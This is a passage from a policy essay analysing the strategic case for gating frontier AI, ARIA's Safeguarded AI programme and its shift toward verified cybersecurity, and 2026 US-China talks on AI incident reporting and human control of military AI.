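- If α is between 0.25 and 0.5, both would be better off holding back, but each gains by racing whatever the other does.
- If α is above 0.5, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

The value of α depends on how many years *T* the restraint lasts and on the share α₀ of AI's normal value that the powers earn during those years. With Dalrymple's discount rate of 5.33 per cent a year, and γ = 1/1.0533,

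α = γᵀ + (1 − γᵀ)α₀.

| | Years of restraint | Value earned meanwhile | α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What people believed in 2024 | 30 | 3% | 0.23 |
| What they might believe after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 0.54 |
| What Dalrymple thought would then be true | 10 | 17% | 0.66 |

The programme therefore aimed to move opinion from the first row to the second, where agreement becomes rational. The figures are Dalrymple's estimates, and the 50 per cent risk of disaster reflects ignorance of the true risk, so the table illustrates the strategy and isn't a forecast.

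The model also shows how much verification would matter. Let π be the probability that the other power is really holding back. Holding back then yields πα, and racing yields 0.25 + 0.25π, so a power should hold back only if

π ≥ 0.25/(α − 0.25).

The more gated AI earns, the less the agreement depends on being able to inspect a rival. Each power has to be about 87 per cent sure that the other is complying when α = 0.54, but only about 60 per cent sure when α = 0.66.

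### Why the programme changed course

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning strand shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple told ARIA that he would probably have selected none of the applicants, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to provide many of the same abilities. ARIA moved the strand's £18 million into tools for modelling and proof.

ARIA later cancelled the next funding round for physical applications such as energy and supply chains, but let existing projects finish. That round was meant to provide the programme's economic demonstration. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme was meant to offer a much safer way of deploying AI than general-purpose chat access. ARIA had assumed that companies might not make dangerous dual-use AI openly available. It says rapid progress has proved this assumption false, and a gate can't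 control access to a capability that people can already get without it.

Nora Ammann, who helped run the programme from the start, has since replaced Dalrymple as director, and he is now its technical adviser. In her May 2026 plan, she says that timely international consensus on gates has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. For example, Dalrymple has suggested a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where internet connections have replaced dedicated wires.

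Resilience works better in a race than an agreement does, because nobody has to check on their rivals or wait for them. A power company that installs a verified firewall is harder to attack whether or not anyone else installs one. But the firewall protects people only from attacks that pass through it, whereas a general agreement on gates would limit what the most powerful AI systems could do.

ARIA's change of course is good evidence that a plan to gate frontier AI should not depend on quick international agreement, because the people who reached this conclusion had strong reasons to want the opposite. ARIA increased its funding for proof tools, so the change is not evidence that gates don't work. Nor does it show that economic demonstrations fail to persuade governments, since ARIA cancelled the main round before it began. Ammann's statement is a judgement about timing, not an account of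 a failed negotiation. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and its plan still includes research on making proofs trustworthy across organisations, which any later agreement would need.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they held a dialogue on AI as part of their trade negotiations for the first time, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold further talks and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

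The incident channel would deal with failures after they happen. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought the governments might manage to notify each other of incidents but did not expect comprehensive rules for AI. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then need a common threshold for telling each other. He suggested one trigger might be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Such a report could reveal that a company had no working gate, but only if the company's government chose to pass it on.

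One aim of the dialogue comes closer to checking gates. Before the next summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share best practices for testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Officials who can agree on how to test a model might eventually agree on what a certificate should contain, and they would not have to reveal any company's code to do so.

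Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. China's account of the meeting also included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.

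This promise would be simple to specify: the system may launch an operation only if it holds a signed order from an authorised officer. Engineers could probably prove that a small launch-control program obeys the rule. But the proof would not show whether the officer had thought about the order or merely clicked "approve". It would also be worthless to the other side without evidence that the armed forces used that program, and neither country is likely to let its rival attach measuring equipment to its weapons.

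Competition over chips also makes attestation harder. A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those rented in overseas data centres. Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If the two countries end up with separate hardware, each would have to accept signatures from chips that its rival designed and made.

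Political support for binding rules is also weak on the American side. At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to play a central role in governing AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. An agreement to share testing methods would fit both positions, but mutual inspection of gates would require the United States to accept the kind of international control that Trump has just rejected.
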